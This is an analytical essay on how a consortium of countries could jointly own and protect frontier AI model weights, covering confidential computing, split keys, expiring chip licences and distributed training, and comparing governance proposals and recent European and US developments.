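Confidential computing keeps data in a protected area of the hardware and encrypts any data that leaves it, so the owner of a data centre can run a machine without being able to read what it processes. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a server that does this with Intel processors and eight NVIDIA AI chips. The server encrypts the processors' memory, their links to the AI chips and the links between the chips. It also produces an attestation, a signed report of the software it has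 loaded, and anyone can check that the signature traces back to the manufacturer.

A consortium could combine attestation with a split key:

1. The host starts the server in protected mode, and the server sends its attestation to the key holders.
2. Each holder checks that the software is the version the members approved.
3. If it is, the holder sends its share of the key, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.
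4. Once *k* shares have arrived, the protected area rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the start-up Mithril Security have built a small demonstration of a similar arrangement. The custodian of a valuable model lets an untrusted borrower run it on the borrower's own machines without direct access to the weights. In a consortium, the host would be the borrower.

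When configured well, the protection slows computing only modestly. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1 to 3 percent of speed when a server answered users, and 10 to 13 percent when eight chips trained a model together. Poor configuration raised the loss to between 30 and 40 percent. They work for the company Confidential.ai, which probably has an interest in low figures. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025), written at the university ETH Zurich, reported a loss of 4 to 8 percent on an older NVIDIA chip.

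These tests measured speed, not whether the protection could be broken. Asad and Grunseid also used a single server, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of servers that constantly exchange data. They explain why traffic between servers is harder to protect but give no figure for how much protecting it would slow training.

The host's physical access is the biggest weakness. Researchers have repeatedly defeated such protections by tampering with hardware they could physically access, and a host state could work on the machines for months with a national laboratory's help. Inspectors from other members, cameras and sealed cabinets would make tampering harder to hide but would not stop a host that had decided to expel the inspectors.

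The members must also trust the chip manufacturer, because anyone who could sign false attestations could make an ordinary computer look like a protected one and collect the shares of the key. Intel and NVIDIA are both American, so a consortium formed to reduce dependence on the United States would still depend on American companies to stop its host from obtaining the key.

An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe. As with threshold signatures, key holders can approve what they don't understand, so each member needs its own engineers who can read the code.

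### Computing on secret-shared data

The members could avoid this reliance on protected chips by never putting the weights together, even during use. Each member's server would hold a share of every number, and the servers would compute on the shares. For addition, each server only has to add its own shares, but multiplication requires random numbers prepared in advance.

Suppose two servers have to multiply a weight of 6 by an input of 7 without either server seeing those numbers. A dealer has already given them shares of two random numbers, 2 and 3, and of their product, 6. The servers reveal only the differences, 6 − 2 = 4 and 7 − 3 = 4. They can then calculate shares of

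6 + (4 × 3) + (4 × 2) + (4 × 4) = 42,

which is the right answer. In practice they do this with remainders, as in Shamir's method, so the differences reveal nothing about the weight or the input. Each set of random numbers is safe to use only once, and a large model performs billions of multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. Its two servers took 8.9 seconds to process a 64-token text with LLaMA-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and used up 134 gigabytes of prepared material. A consortium's task is harder, because the system hides the user's text but by default treats the weights as public. It also assumes that both servers follow the rules and do not collude.

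Distance between the servers makes it much slower. Ma and colleagues estimate that processing a 128-token text with BERT-base, a much smaller model, would take 3.4 seconds with a delay of half a millisecond between the servers, and 9.9 seconds with a delay of four milliseconds and a slower connection. Their formula implies about 1,100 exchanges, one after another, so the same task would take about 50 seconds if the servers were in different countries with a delay of 40 milliseconds.

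Other measurements also show large slowdowns. *Federated Inference* (2026) reports that computing on shares took roughly 50 to 200 times as long as ordinary computing, excluding network delay. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites an earlier system that needed about five minutes for each LLaMA-7B token. Computing on encrypted data with a single server is even slower. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) projects that just one of the operations needed by a model with eight billion weights would take about 26 minutes per token.

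Special hardware could make these computations faster. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, propose building a small protected module into each AI chip to produce the random material there. They estimate that this would make one such computation about 11 times faster, and it would also detect servers that deviate from the protocol. But they acknowledge that the design "relocates trust to the modules rather than removing it", and they do not cover physical attacks. The members would therefore again rely on protected hardware in the host's building.

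Computing on shares is improving quickly, but it is not yet a practical way to run a frontier model, because frontier models are far larger than any of these test models.

### Different layers in different countries

Splitting the model by layers is a cheaper way to keep any one country from holding all of it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Country A could hold the first third of the layers, country B the second and country C the last, and only intermediate results would cross borders.

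The delay is a problem because a model generates one token at a time. If each token has to travel from A to B, from B to C and back to A, and each crossing takes 40 milliseconds, the crossings take 120 milliseconds. One user can then receive at most

1 / 0.12 ≈ 8 tokens a second,

even if the chips compute instantly. That is tolerable for reading a short answer. But a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers would spend 20 minutes on border crossings alone. The sites can serve many users at once, so the total output need not fall nearly as much. A small model can also guess several tokens ahead for the large one to check together, which saves some crossings.

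If the members divide a model's layers among countries, the system needs every site to run, so any one host can stop it. The members can fix this by giving each group of layers to two countries, but each extra copy creates another place where weights could be stolen.

A thief could also collect the layers one site at a time, much as Urenco's secrets leaked from two countries in different decades. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that regularly scrambles the weights on both sides of each boundary so that the changes cancel out. Suppose one site multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies the result by 5, which together multiply the input by 30. If the first site doubles its number to 12 and the second halves its number to 2.5, the total is still 30, but a thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15. The real method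 uses large random matrices, which the sites discard after each change.

Scrambling every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to the time needed to answer users. In the tests, turning mismatched pieces back into a working model took at least 60 percent of the training data needed to start from scratch. That would deter an individual, but a rich government might still find it worthwhile to save up to 40 percent of the data. The test models had about a billion weights or fewer. The method works only if no one holds all the layers at the same moment, so it gives no protection if all the hosts collude.

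Pluralis Research, where Long and colleagues work, has also trained a larger model with its layers divided among contributors. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a public run in which 330 contributed computers, mostly with consumer chips and ordinary internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. The model had seven groups of layers, and each contributor held only one group. Per unit of computing power, the run processed 63 percent as much text as a conventional cluster.

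According to Avraham and colleagues, no single party ever had the full weights. But Pluralis's servers saved copies of the model during the run and controlled who could join, so the company could probably have assembled the full weights. A consortium that divided a model's layers among three countries would have the same problem if it let the operator keep all the backups.

### Kill switches and expiring licences

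The members might also want a way to shut down the chips if the host seized them. A kill switch that relies on a signal from the members is unreliable because the host controls the cables and can block the signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless somebody renews it.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such a licence could work. A cryptographic code unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that up, it shuts down or slows until it gets a new code. A licence could also run for a set time.

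| What happens | Kill switch | Expiring licence |
|---|---|---|
| The host cuts the connection | The chips keep running | The chips stop when the licence ends |
| The members can't agree | The chips keep running | The chips stop |
| The network fails for a long time | The chips keep running | The chips stop unless a licence arrives another way |
| Somebody steals the signing keys | The thief can stop the project | The thief can keep the chips running |
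| The members lose the signing keys | They can't stop the chips | The chips become useless |

Expiring licences work against a hostile host because the chips stop unless members sign a renewal. This also lets members halt the project by refusing to sign. If any one member's signature is enough, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests it could be, the host can renew the licence alone, but requiring every signature gives each member a veto. If five of seven members must sign, the host and one ally cannot keep the chips running by themselves, and stopping the chips takes three refusals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the power to halt computing as the whole purpose of a licence. In a consortium, that power is also a danger because a group losing a budget dispute could threaten to let the licence lapse.

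The members could limit this threat by issuing separate licences for training and use. A member that refused to sign might then stop the next training run, but hospitals and ministries would keep the model they already have. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* similarly mentions a basic set of safe actions that a chip would always allow.

A shorter licence gives a host less time to use chips it has seized, but it also gives the operator less time to fix an accidental interruption before the chips stop. Under a seven-day licence, a host that took over a 90-day training run could complete at most about 8 percent of it before the chips stopped. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps days, for the operator to restore a broken connection or have new licences delivered by hand. It also recommends requiring several independent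 parties to sign, backing up the signing keys in different places, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

These measures would not help against a host that copied the weights and ran them on other chips. Copying the two-terabyte file would take half an hour, far less than any sensible licence period. Licences therefore work much better against a host with few chips outside the project than against the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

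The technology also isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes controls embedded in the hardware as largely theoretical. The most detailed design it reviews, by a researcher named Petrie, would spread thousands of small locks across each chip, so that removing one would achieve little. New chips take years to design and make, and even longer to replace those already in use.

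*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a finer version, in which chips run only jobs that a verifier has approved and signed, is two to five years away. Members could then approve a particular training run instead of a week of unrestricted computing, but the verifier might need detailed access to the algorithms. A consortium that starts building now would have to rely on other protections for its first few years or persuade a chip maker to change its plans.

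### Training one model across distant data centres

Spreading the chips among several countries would reduce what any host could seize. Until recently this was impractical for training, because the sites had to exchange corrections to the whole model after every step. A method called DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind, lets each site train by itself for many steps before it reports back. With *M* sites, a coordinating program takes the average change,

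*Δ* = (1/*M*) × [(*θ* − *θ*₁) + (*θ* − *θ*₂) + … + (*θ* − *θ*ₘ)],

where *θ* is the last shared version of the weights and *θ*₁ to *θ*ₘ are the versions the sites have now. It uses this average to update the shared version, which it sends back to the sites.

The latest form, which a Google team describes in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), divides the weights into 24 parts and exchanges one part at each step. The sites don't wait for one another, so a breakdown at one doesn't stop the rest. The team trained a model with 12 billion weights at eight sites in four regions of the United States, at about the same speed as training would have run in a single data centre. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, according to Google's announcement of the results, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026).

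Models trained this way also lost little quality, averaging 64.1 percent on a set of tests, against 64.4 percent for ordinary training, in a comparison that Douillard reports. Ordinary training across the same distant sites was at least 10 to 20 times slower, although the team concedes that this comparison was somewhat contrived because nobody had arranged faster connections for the ordinary method.

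In a simulation with eight data centres and a model of five billion weights, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second of bandwidth and ordinary training needed 198. The new method would need about 3.3 if the sites didn't compress what they send. If the requirement grows in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model that takes five seconds per step would need roughly 34 gigabits a second with compression. Connections of that size between countries are available, so bandwidth probably isn't the main obstacle.

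Sites can also divide the model while they train it. *Bandwidth-Aware and Cost-Efficient Pipeline Parallel Scheduling in Geo-Distributed LLM Training* (2026) notes that dividing it by layers usually means sending much less data between regions than ordinary training with full copies. *FoMoE* (Sani, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the model by experts, which are groups of weights found in many large models. Each token uses only a few experts. Each site holds some of the experts and skips the ones it lacks, which cut the data exchanged by a factor of up to 1.42 compared with other efficient methods.

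| System | Largest model trained | Sites | Efficiency | Who has all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion weights, in the distant-site test | Eight, in four US regions | About the speed of a single site | Every site |
| Agora | 8.6 billion | 330 computers on the internet | 63% of a conventional cluster | No contributor, but probably the operator |
| FoMoE | Small test models; larger ones only modelled | Simulated | Up to 1.4 times faster than with full copies | No site, if the experts are divided, but the coordinator does |

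FoMoE was designed to save memory and bandwidth, not to keep secrets, and it would protect a model less well than dividing the layers. Every site still holds all the weights outside the experts. If experts make up 60 percent of a model's weights, each of four sites would hold the other 40 percent plus a quarter of the expert weights, or 55 percent in all. Each site's share is also a working model, though weaker than the full one.

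All of these models are small by frontier standards. Sani and colleagues note that Google trained Gemini 2.5, a frontier model in its day, across connected data centres, so the general approach works at a large scale. But Google owned those data centres and had no reason to fear that a site's operator would take the model.

### Choosing the sites

In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had about 946 megawatts of IT power in September 2026. If a consortium built a single site of that size, the host could seize or shut down nearly all of the consortium's computing power. Dividing the same capacity equally among five sites would put about 189 megawatts at each. To keep the full capacity after losing any one site, the members would need 237 megawatts at each, or about 1,180 in total.

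It is also easier to find power for smaller sites, and the Google results suggest that the members would lose little speed by spreading out. But if five countries each host a site using Decoupled DiLoCo, all five governments could copy the whole model. Dividing the layers among the sites avoids this but slows training and gives a veto to every host that holds the only copy of its layers.

Some designs protect members by letting each one keep its own copy of the model. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, from a meeting in Paris in May 2026, sets out a plan in which every participant receives a shared base model, trains it further on its own data and may send back the changes. One organiser described the aim as "anti-capture", meaning that nobody can later take the model away from a participant. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a guest post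 on the OECD's AI site, similarly proposes that countries share the cost of training at a few core facilities and then run the model independently.

Giving every member a readable copy of the weights is a very good defence against a host denying the others access to the current model, though the host could still keep the next one to itself. However, no member can then control what the others do with their copies, and the model is only as secure as the most careless member. That risk may be acceptable for a model that the members would be willing to publish anyway, but it would be reckless for one that could help somebody build a biological weapon.

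For a dangerous model, a better compromise would be to keep encrypted copies in every member state, split the key, and run the decrypted model at only two or three sites with confidential computing. Each site should be in a different country and able to serve the others' users. Members outside those countries would also need some chips of their own. If the host of the main site broke away, *k* of the other key holders could decrypt a backup and restart the service within days, although the host might well have kept a copy.

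## Published designs for a jointly owned AI project

The philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026) proposes a design that combines several of these protections. It gives member states weighted votes, puts data centres in several countries and divides control of the model weights. MacAskill added a draft treaty in plain English. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

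MacAskill calls the project "Intelsat for AGI". He admits that the specifics are almost certainly wrong, but gives them so that other people can find the mistakes. This is useful because few proposals for a joint AI project are precise enough for readers to work out how many votes each member would have.

### Intelsat for AGI

The project would have nine founding countries. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. The other four, Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, make products essential to the chip industry. Taiwan could join later, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to take part.

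Votes would follow equity, which the draft treaty divides like this:

| Holder | Equity | Does it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally by country and half by population | The design doesn't say |
| Later buyers: countries, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | Only if the buyer is a country |

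A country is in good standing if it has not attacked the members or trained very large models without permission. It then gets cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a promise that the members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other countries lose all AI-related trade.

Members would also need the project's approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as those companies would otherwise attempt.

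Most decisions would need a simple majority of the votes. Major ones would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill says the kill switches and the encryption are included because the United States might take full control of the data centres once AGI exists.

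All of this would be interim, as in 1964. The members would have to make a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

### Counting the votes

The United States could pass any ordinary decision alone, because it would always have more than half of the votes. The other members could not pass a major decision over its objection, because they would need two thirds of the votes and would hold at most 48 percent.

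The American share of the votes would be 52 percent only if all the equity voted. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, and neither do shares that nobody has bought yet. Suppose that other countries buy *v* of the 23 points on sale. The American share of the votes is then

52 / (77 + *v*)

if the reserve for countries in good standing votes, and 52 / (67 + *v*) if it doesn't.

| Who has bought the 23% | US share if the reserve votes | US share if it doesn't |
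|---|---|---|
| Countries, all of it | 52.0% | 57.8% |
| Countries half, companies half | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Companies, all of it, or nobody yet | 67.5% | 77.6% |

In the last row, the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself, so it would start with that much before the first sale. It loses its two thirds once other countries have bought more than one point if the reserve votes, or more than eleven if it doesn't. The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most of those are American, so American firms could keep their government above two thirds by buying shares before other countries do.

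At the other extreme, when countries have bought all the shares and every share votes, the rule is strict. The United States then needs another 14.7 points to pass a proposal, and the other founders together have 15, so a proposal that all nine founders support would pass by a third of a point. The check on the United States is therefore weakest in the first years, when the project would choose its contractor and its sites.

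The second condition, the consent of two thirds of the founders, is the main limit on US control in those years. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need five allies, and any four founders could block a major decision. The Five Eyes countries would be one vote short of six, while the four chip-making countries could block a decision together. Decrypting the weights would also take six founders, but six of the eight allies could do that without the United States, which they could not do in a vote.

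But this condition appears only in the main text of Forethought's note. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, with no reference to the founders. It also omits the kill switches and the divided weights. These omissions are probably oversights, but they would matter a great deal in a real treaty. Amendments count as major decisions under the draft, so with 67.5 percent of the votes the United States could rewrite the treaty by itself. The draft also places half the computing in the United States and half in "a Founding Member country or countries", which, read literally, lets the United States host the second half too.

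The treaty's list of major decisions is fairly long. It includes:

- the choice of the company that develops the AI
- limits on the values that company trains into the AI, for instance a ban on loyalty to one country
- when to deploy a model or release its weights
- whether to hand intellectual property to a private company
- which countries to exclude, and which are in good standing
- amendments and enforcement.

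The list doesn't include the budget, the size and timing of training runs, or the appointment of whoever runs the project. It also leaves unclear whether "deploy" covers use inside the project. A government seeking an advantage over its partners might care little about a public release, but it would want to decide who uses the newest model before release, and for what. Under this list, the United States could arguably settle that by simple majority.

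Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment get a seat on the board of governors, which could leave out some founders. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would have about 0.2 percent and no seat. The Netherlands would be close to the 1 percent threshold, even though it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

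Two Intelsat rules would fix much of this. The 1964 rule required major decisions to have a set margin of votes beyond the largest member's own, and the 1971 rule allowed all but three of the governors to override the rest. MacAskill borrows Intelsat's name and weighted votes but neither of these rules. Washington would probably accept the first, since the United States would lose only the power to act alone on major questions, which the main text of the design already denies it. The second asks far more of the United States because it would remove the American veto.

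### Why the United States gets a majority

MacAskill's main reason for giving the United States a majority is feasibility. The United States dominates AI, and the most likely alternative to an international project is American dominance through its companies or its government. A majority for one member also lets the project decide quickly. He would accept American control of ordinary decisions in exchange for real limits on a few important ones, mainly to reduce the chance that any country could use superintelligence to become a world dictatorship.

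In this account, the United States would join partly because its partners would share the cost and their researchers would be more willing to help, as would Americans who would hesitate to work for a purely national project. The United States would also get a secure supply of chips and chip-making equipment. The partners could add pressure by threatening to withhold that equipment, sell it to China, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI". He suggests that they form a coalition before they approach Washington.

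MacAskill concedes that many of these threats look unlikely now, but he thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it. He also thinks the threats needn't be very credible, because "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens" under his plan.

A plan that requires little of the United States is more likely to win support there, but it also protects the partners less. Their bargaining power is greatest before they sign. Afterwards they have paid in, promised to stop training their own frontier models and helped to equip American data centres, and a threat to build a rival would take years to carry out. The promise of a permanent arrangement doesn't help them much either, because a new arrangement would need American votes and, unlike in Intelsat's day, the American lead might be growing five years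 after AGI.

A defender could reply that if the United States is going to build AGI anyway, a partner with a share of the profits, a voice in a few decisions and part of a key is better off than a customer. This seems right, provided the partner could not have done better by joining a different project.

### The alternatives

Nick Bostrom proposed a simpler model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would develop AGI, and people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. Governments would regulate the companies, strengthen their corporate governance and reduce the risk of expropriation. Bostrom thinks this would be more practical than a project modelled on CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI arrives soon, because the companies, stock markets and property law it would rely on already exist.

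The weakness is that shares are mainly a claim on profits. A company's founders can keep control with a special class of shares, and the company is subject to the law of the country it is in, no matter who owns it. Iran, for example, never got any fuel from its indirect share in Eurodif.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, proposed in 2025 that the United States and its allies jointly train frontier AI models in partnership with companies. An international agency would inspect each country's AI regulation, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and more secure than one led by a technology company or a single state. The project would share the main problem of MacAskill's plan, because its leading member would probably also be the main host.

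The Oxford blueprint of November 2025, by Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a partnership of mid-sized powers that excludes both superpowers. It compares the partnership with three other ways of getting frontier AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, or backing national champions. Importing closed models leaves a country vulnerable to being cut off. Open models lag behind and could fall further behind if security agencies stop their release, and national champions duplicate one another's infrastructure. The partnership would minimize its use of computing that is located in non-member states or owned by foreign firms. It could start by renting computing, but the blueprint warns that renting creates dependence over time.

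No likely member of that partnership would be as dominant as the United States is in MacAskill's plan, but the partnership's limited computing capacity would be a problem. According to the blueprint, the United States had computing capacity equivalent to about 1,079,000 NVIDIA H100 chips in October 2025. China had the equivalent of 231,000, and the other six members of the G7 had 79,000 together, about a fourteenth of the American total.

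A fourth proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI far beyond human ability instead of building it jointly. (This is David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, not Adrien Abecassis of the Oxford blueprint.) The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold, and monitor runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

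The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and others could join later. The draft is meant to limit "the number of parties required to modify it", which implies that each of the two could veto changes. A veto would leave the ban in force, whereas in a satellite consortium it can deprive the system of money. Neither country could legally resume training without the other's agreement, although either might cheat or withdraw.

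| Design | Who could command | Who could block | Who hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | The US on ordinary decisions; the US with at least five other founders on major ones | The US; any four founders on major decisions | The US, half; other founders, half |
| Bostrom | Managers and controlling shareholders, under their government's rules | The government of the country where the company is based | At present, mainly the US |
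| Belfield | Probably the US, as leader | Probably the US | Probably the US and some allies |
| Oxford blueprint | Probably no single member | Outside the project, the US through chip supplies | Member states |
| Scher and colleagues | The US and China jointly | Apparently either of them | No joint project to host |

Some Europeans doubt that a joint project is the best use of their money. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a large group of experts, covers both a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign models, but concentrates on access because a successful project would be extremely expensive. Access is cheaper, but it leaves the buyer dependent on the seller's government. A guarantee would therefore be worth most if the weights were already running in Europe or if Europe had something to withhold in return.

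### The European Future AI Initiative

On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), in Paris with the European Commission. The French presidency's press release, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes it as combining public computing capacity with private investment.

The initiative has initial funding of more than €1 billion and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have committed €800 million of new money over five years and that the laboratory will be a non-profit. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) reports that the seven countries would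 pool 100 million hours of chip time a year, but AI agents write that site's articles, so the figure needs confirmation. The laboratory is to study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world.

These are small amounts by the standards of the field. A hundred million hours a year is about 11,400 chips running continuously, less than half of the 24,000 in Jupiter, a German public supercomputer. The private money is €160 million a year, while the Oxford blueprint projects that a single leading training run will cost $2.8 billion in 2027. CFG, a Brussels think tank that wants a "CERN for AI", estimated that this would need €30 to €35 billion in its first three years. On its budget, EFAI could not match the largest American models by copying their methods, which may be why it is looking for new methods.

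Much less is known about who will control it. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) mentions an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, the head of a Polish research institute, but a committee that advises doesn't necessarily decide anything. The founders do not appear to have published:

- how the seven states, the Commission and the private partners will vote, if they vote at all
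- where the laboratory will have its seat
- who will own its models and patents, and whether it will publish the weights
- what happens to a member's computing time if that member leaves.

Some of this may exist in documents that are not public. As of February, an earlier plan called the European Frontier AI initiative, which seems to be the same project, had not settled its funding, location or leadership (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*).

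A non-profit normally has no shareholders, so control depends mainly on who appoints the board. Private partners are providing most of the known money, and a partner that pays a large part of the budget, like a state that does so, could gain influence by threatening to stop. The public computing probably carries less risk of capture by a host. If it comes from machines in several countries, a founder in a dispute with the others could withhold only its own.

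CFG's plan for a larger project offers one way to fill the legal gap, which is to set up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body provided for in the EU's treaties. A Joint Undertaking would be subject to EU law and the EU's Court of Justice as well as to the law of its host. The plan would also admit countries in tiers, so that newer members would not automatically see the most sensitive technology.

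### The export-control order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework, under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the Anthropic episode and concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

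This episode shows that the government most likely to host a joint project has the legal means to withdraw a frontier model within days, and has been willing to use them. It was not capture, because Anthropic is a private company and no other state had a right to its models. An order to withdraw a model is not a decision of the project, so voting rules do not apply to it. Its effect depends on whether it reaches the people, machines and chips that keep the model running.

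MacAskill's project would have been very vulnerable to US action, because its contractor would probably be an American company that had to obey the US government, and half of its computing would be on American soil. His draft treaty contains no immunity and no exemption from export bans of the kind EUMETSAT has. The kill switches would not have helped, because they let a partner stop the system, and the United States would already have stopped it.

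The partners would still have had the other half of the computing, and six of the eight together could have decrypted a copy of the weights. But they would also have needed staff who could run the model without the contractor. American export rules can apply to American technology abroad, so the contractor's engineers in Canada or Japan might have broken the law by helping. Six governments would also have had to defy their most important ally, and they might well have still been undecided on July 1.

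Bostrom's model has been tested almost directly, because Anthropic already had foreign shareholders, including the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and their shares gave them no way to keep the models available. A much larger foreign shareholding might make a government more cautious about hurting the company, but nobody outside the government knows whether it considered this in June. Belfield's partnership would be vulnerable in the same way as MacAskill's if American companies ran it from American sites. Scher and colleagues' agreement would have no joint model to withdraw, and it relies on governments being able to stop AI work on their own territory.

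The Oxford blueprint would have held up best. A project that trained its models in member states, on machines it owned and with its own staff, could have ignored the order for 19 days, and probably for much longer, because chips already installed keep working when deliveries stop. A long embargo would be harder to withstand, because chips fail and become outdated. When the EU opened bidding for up to seven large AI data centres in July, Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, noted that their chips would still be American. EFAI's chips are likely to be American for some years too.

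Leaving out the United States also doesn't remove the host country's power over the project. If France housed the main site, it could order a model's withdrawal. The EU offers some protection that an alliance between continents would lack, because its export rules let most sensitive goods move freely between member states and its courts can hear a complaint against a government that interferes. But the EU treaties make exceptions for national security, which a host would probably cite. Britain, Canada or Japan would not have this protection if they joined.

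As an open laboratory, EFAI could also publish its model weights, and no host could then withdraw them. It could not do this with a model that a government had good reason to stop.

That possibility deserves some weight in judging the June order too. A host may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous, and a project that nobody can halt would be worse than one that a host can halt too easily. A treaty could let the host suspend a model immediately but end the suspension after, say, 30 days unless enough other members vote to extend it. The American right to withhold weather data from EUMETSAT's satellites had a similar limit of 120 days. The June withdrawal would have fitted within a 30-day limit, and whoever ordered it would have known that going any further required persuading the other members. The clause would bind the host's government only as far as the host's courts applied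 it, so the other members would still need a working copy of the model abroad.

### Would the checks lose the race?

All these checks take time. A rival without partners can approve a training run in an afternoon. If a project that answers to nine governments falls behind, its rules will govern a model that no longer matters. MacAskill lists this among the main drawbacks of an international project, along with incompetence and the greater difficulty of keeping secrets when more countries share them. CFG, writing about the planned European laboratory, also advises against decisions by consensus.

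EFAI's history gives the objection some support. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that, as of January 2026, the planned laboratory was due to launch in late March. If EFAI is the same project, it launched eight months late and will start work almost a year and a half after its announcement in November 2025. But the delay came from setting the project up, before any voting rule could have slowed it. That seems a better reason to keep the founding group small, as MacAskill does, than to give one member control.

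A project with a longer lead can tolerate more delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A decision that stopped all work for three weeks would use up about 12 percent of that lead, and four such decisions in a year would use up nearly half. However, few decisions need to stop all work. Engineers can keep training the next model while governments argue about releasing the last one. Members can also vote on a year's plans at a time, so that engineers don't have to wait for a meeting before starting a training run.

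MacAskill replies that the project would make the race less intense. Members would stop competing with one another and put their money into larger training runs, and the resulting lead would let them pause for a few months when they most needed to. This depends heavily on China. He would encourage China to join and reward countries that stayed out of the race, but if China refused, the project would still have a serious competitor. Scher and colleagues reject the objection's premise. They think winning the race would be as dangerous as losing it, because nobody yet knows how to control what the winner would build.

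The objection about delay is a strong one against requiring unanimity, but fairly weak if the rule covers only a short list of major decisions with deadlines. It is also easy to misuse, since the member with the most votes will usually be the one complaining. Drafters could partly address this by specifying in advance what happens if a deadline passes without a decision. An approved training run could continue, while the release of a dangerous model, or the transfer of its weights to one member, could remain blocked until enough founders approved it.
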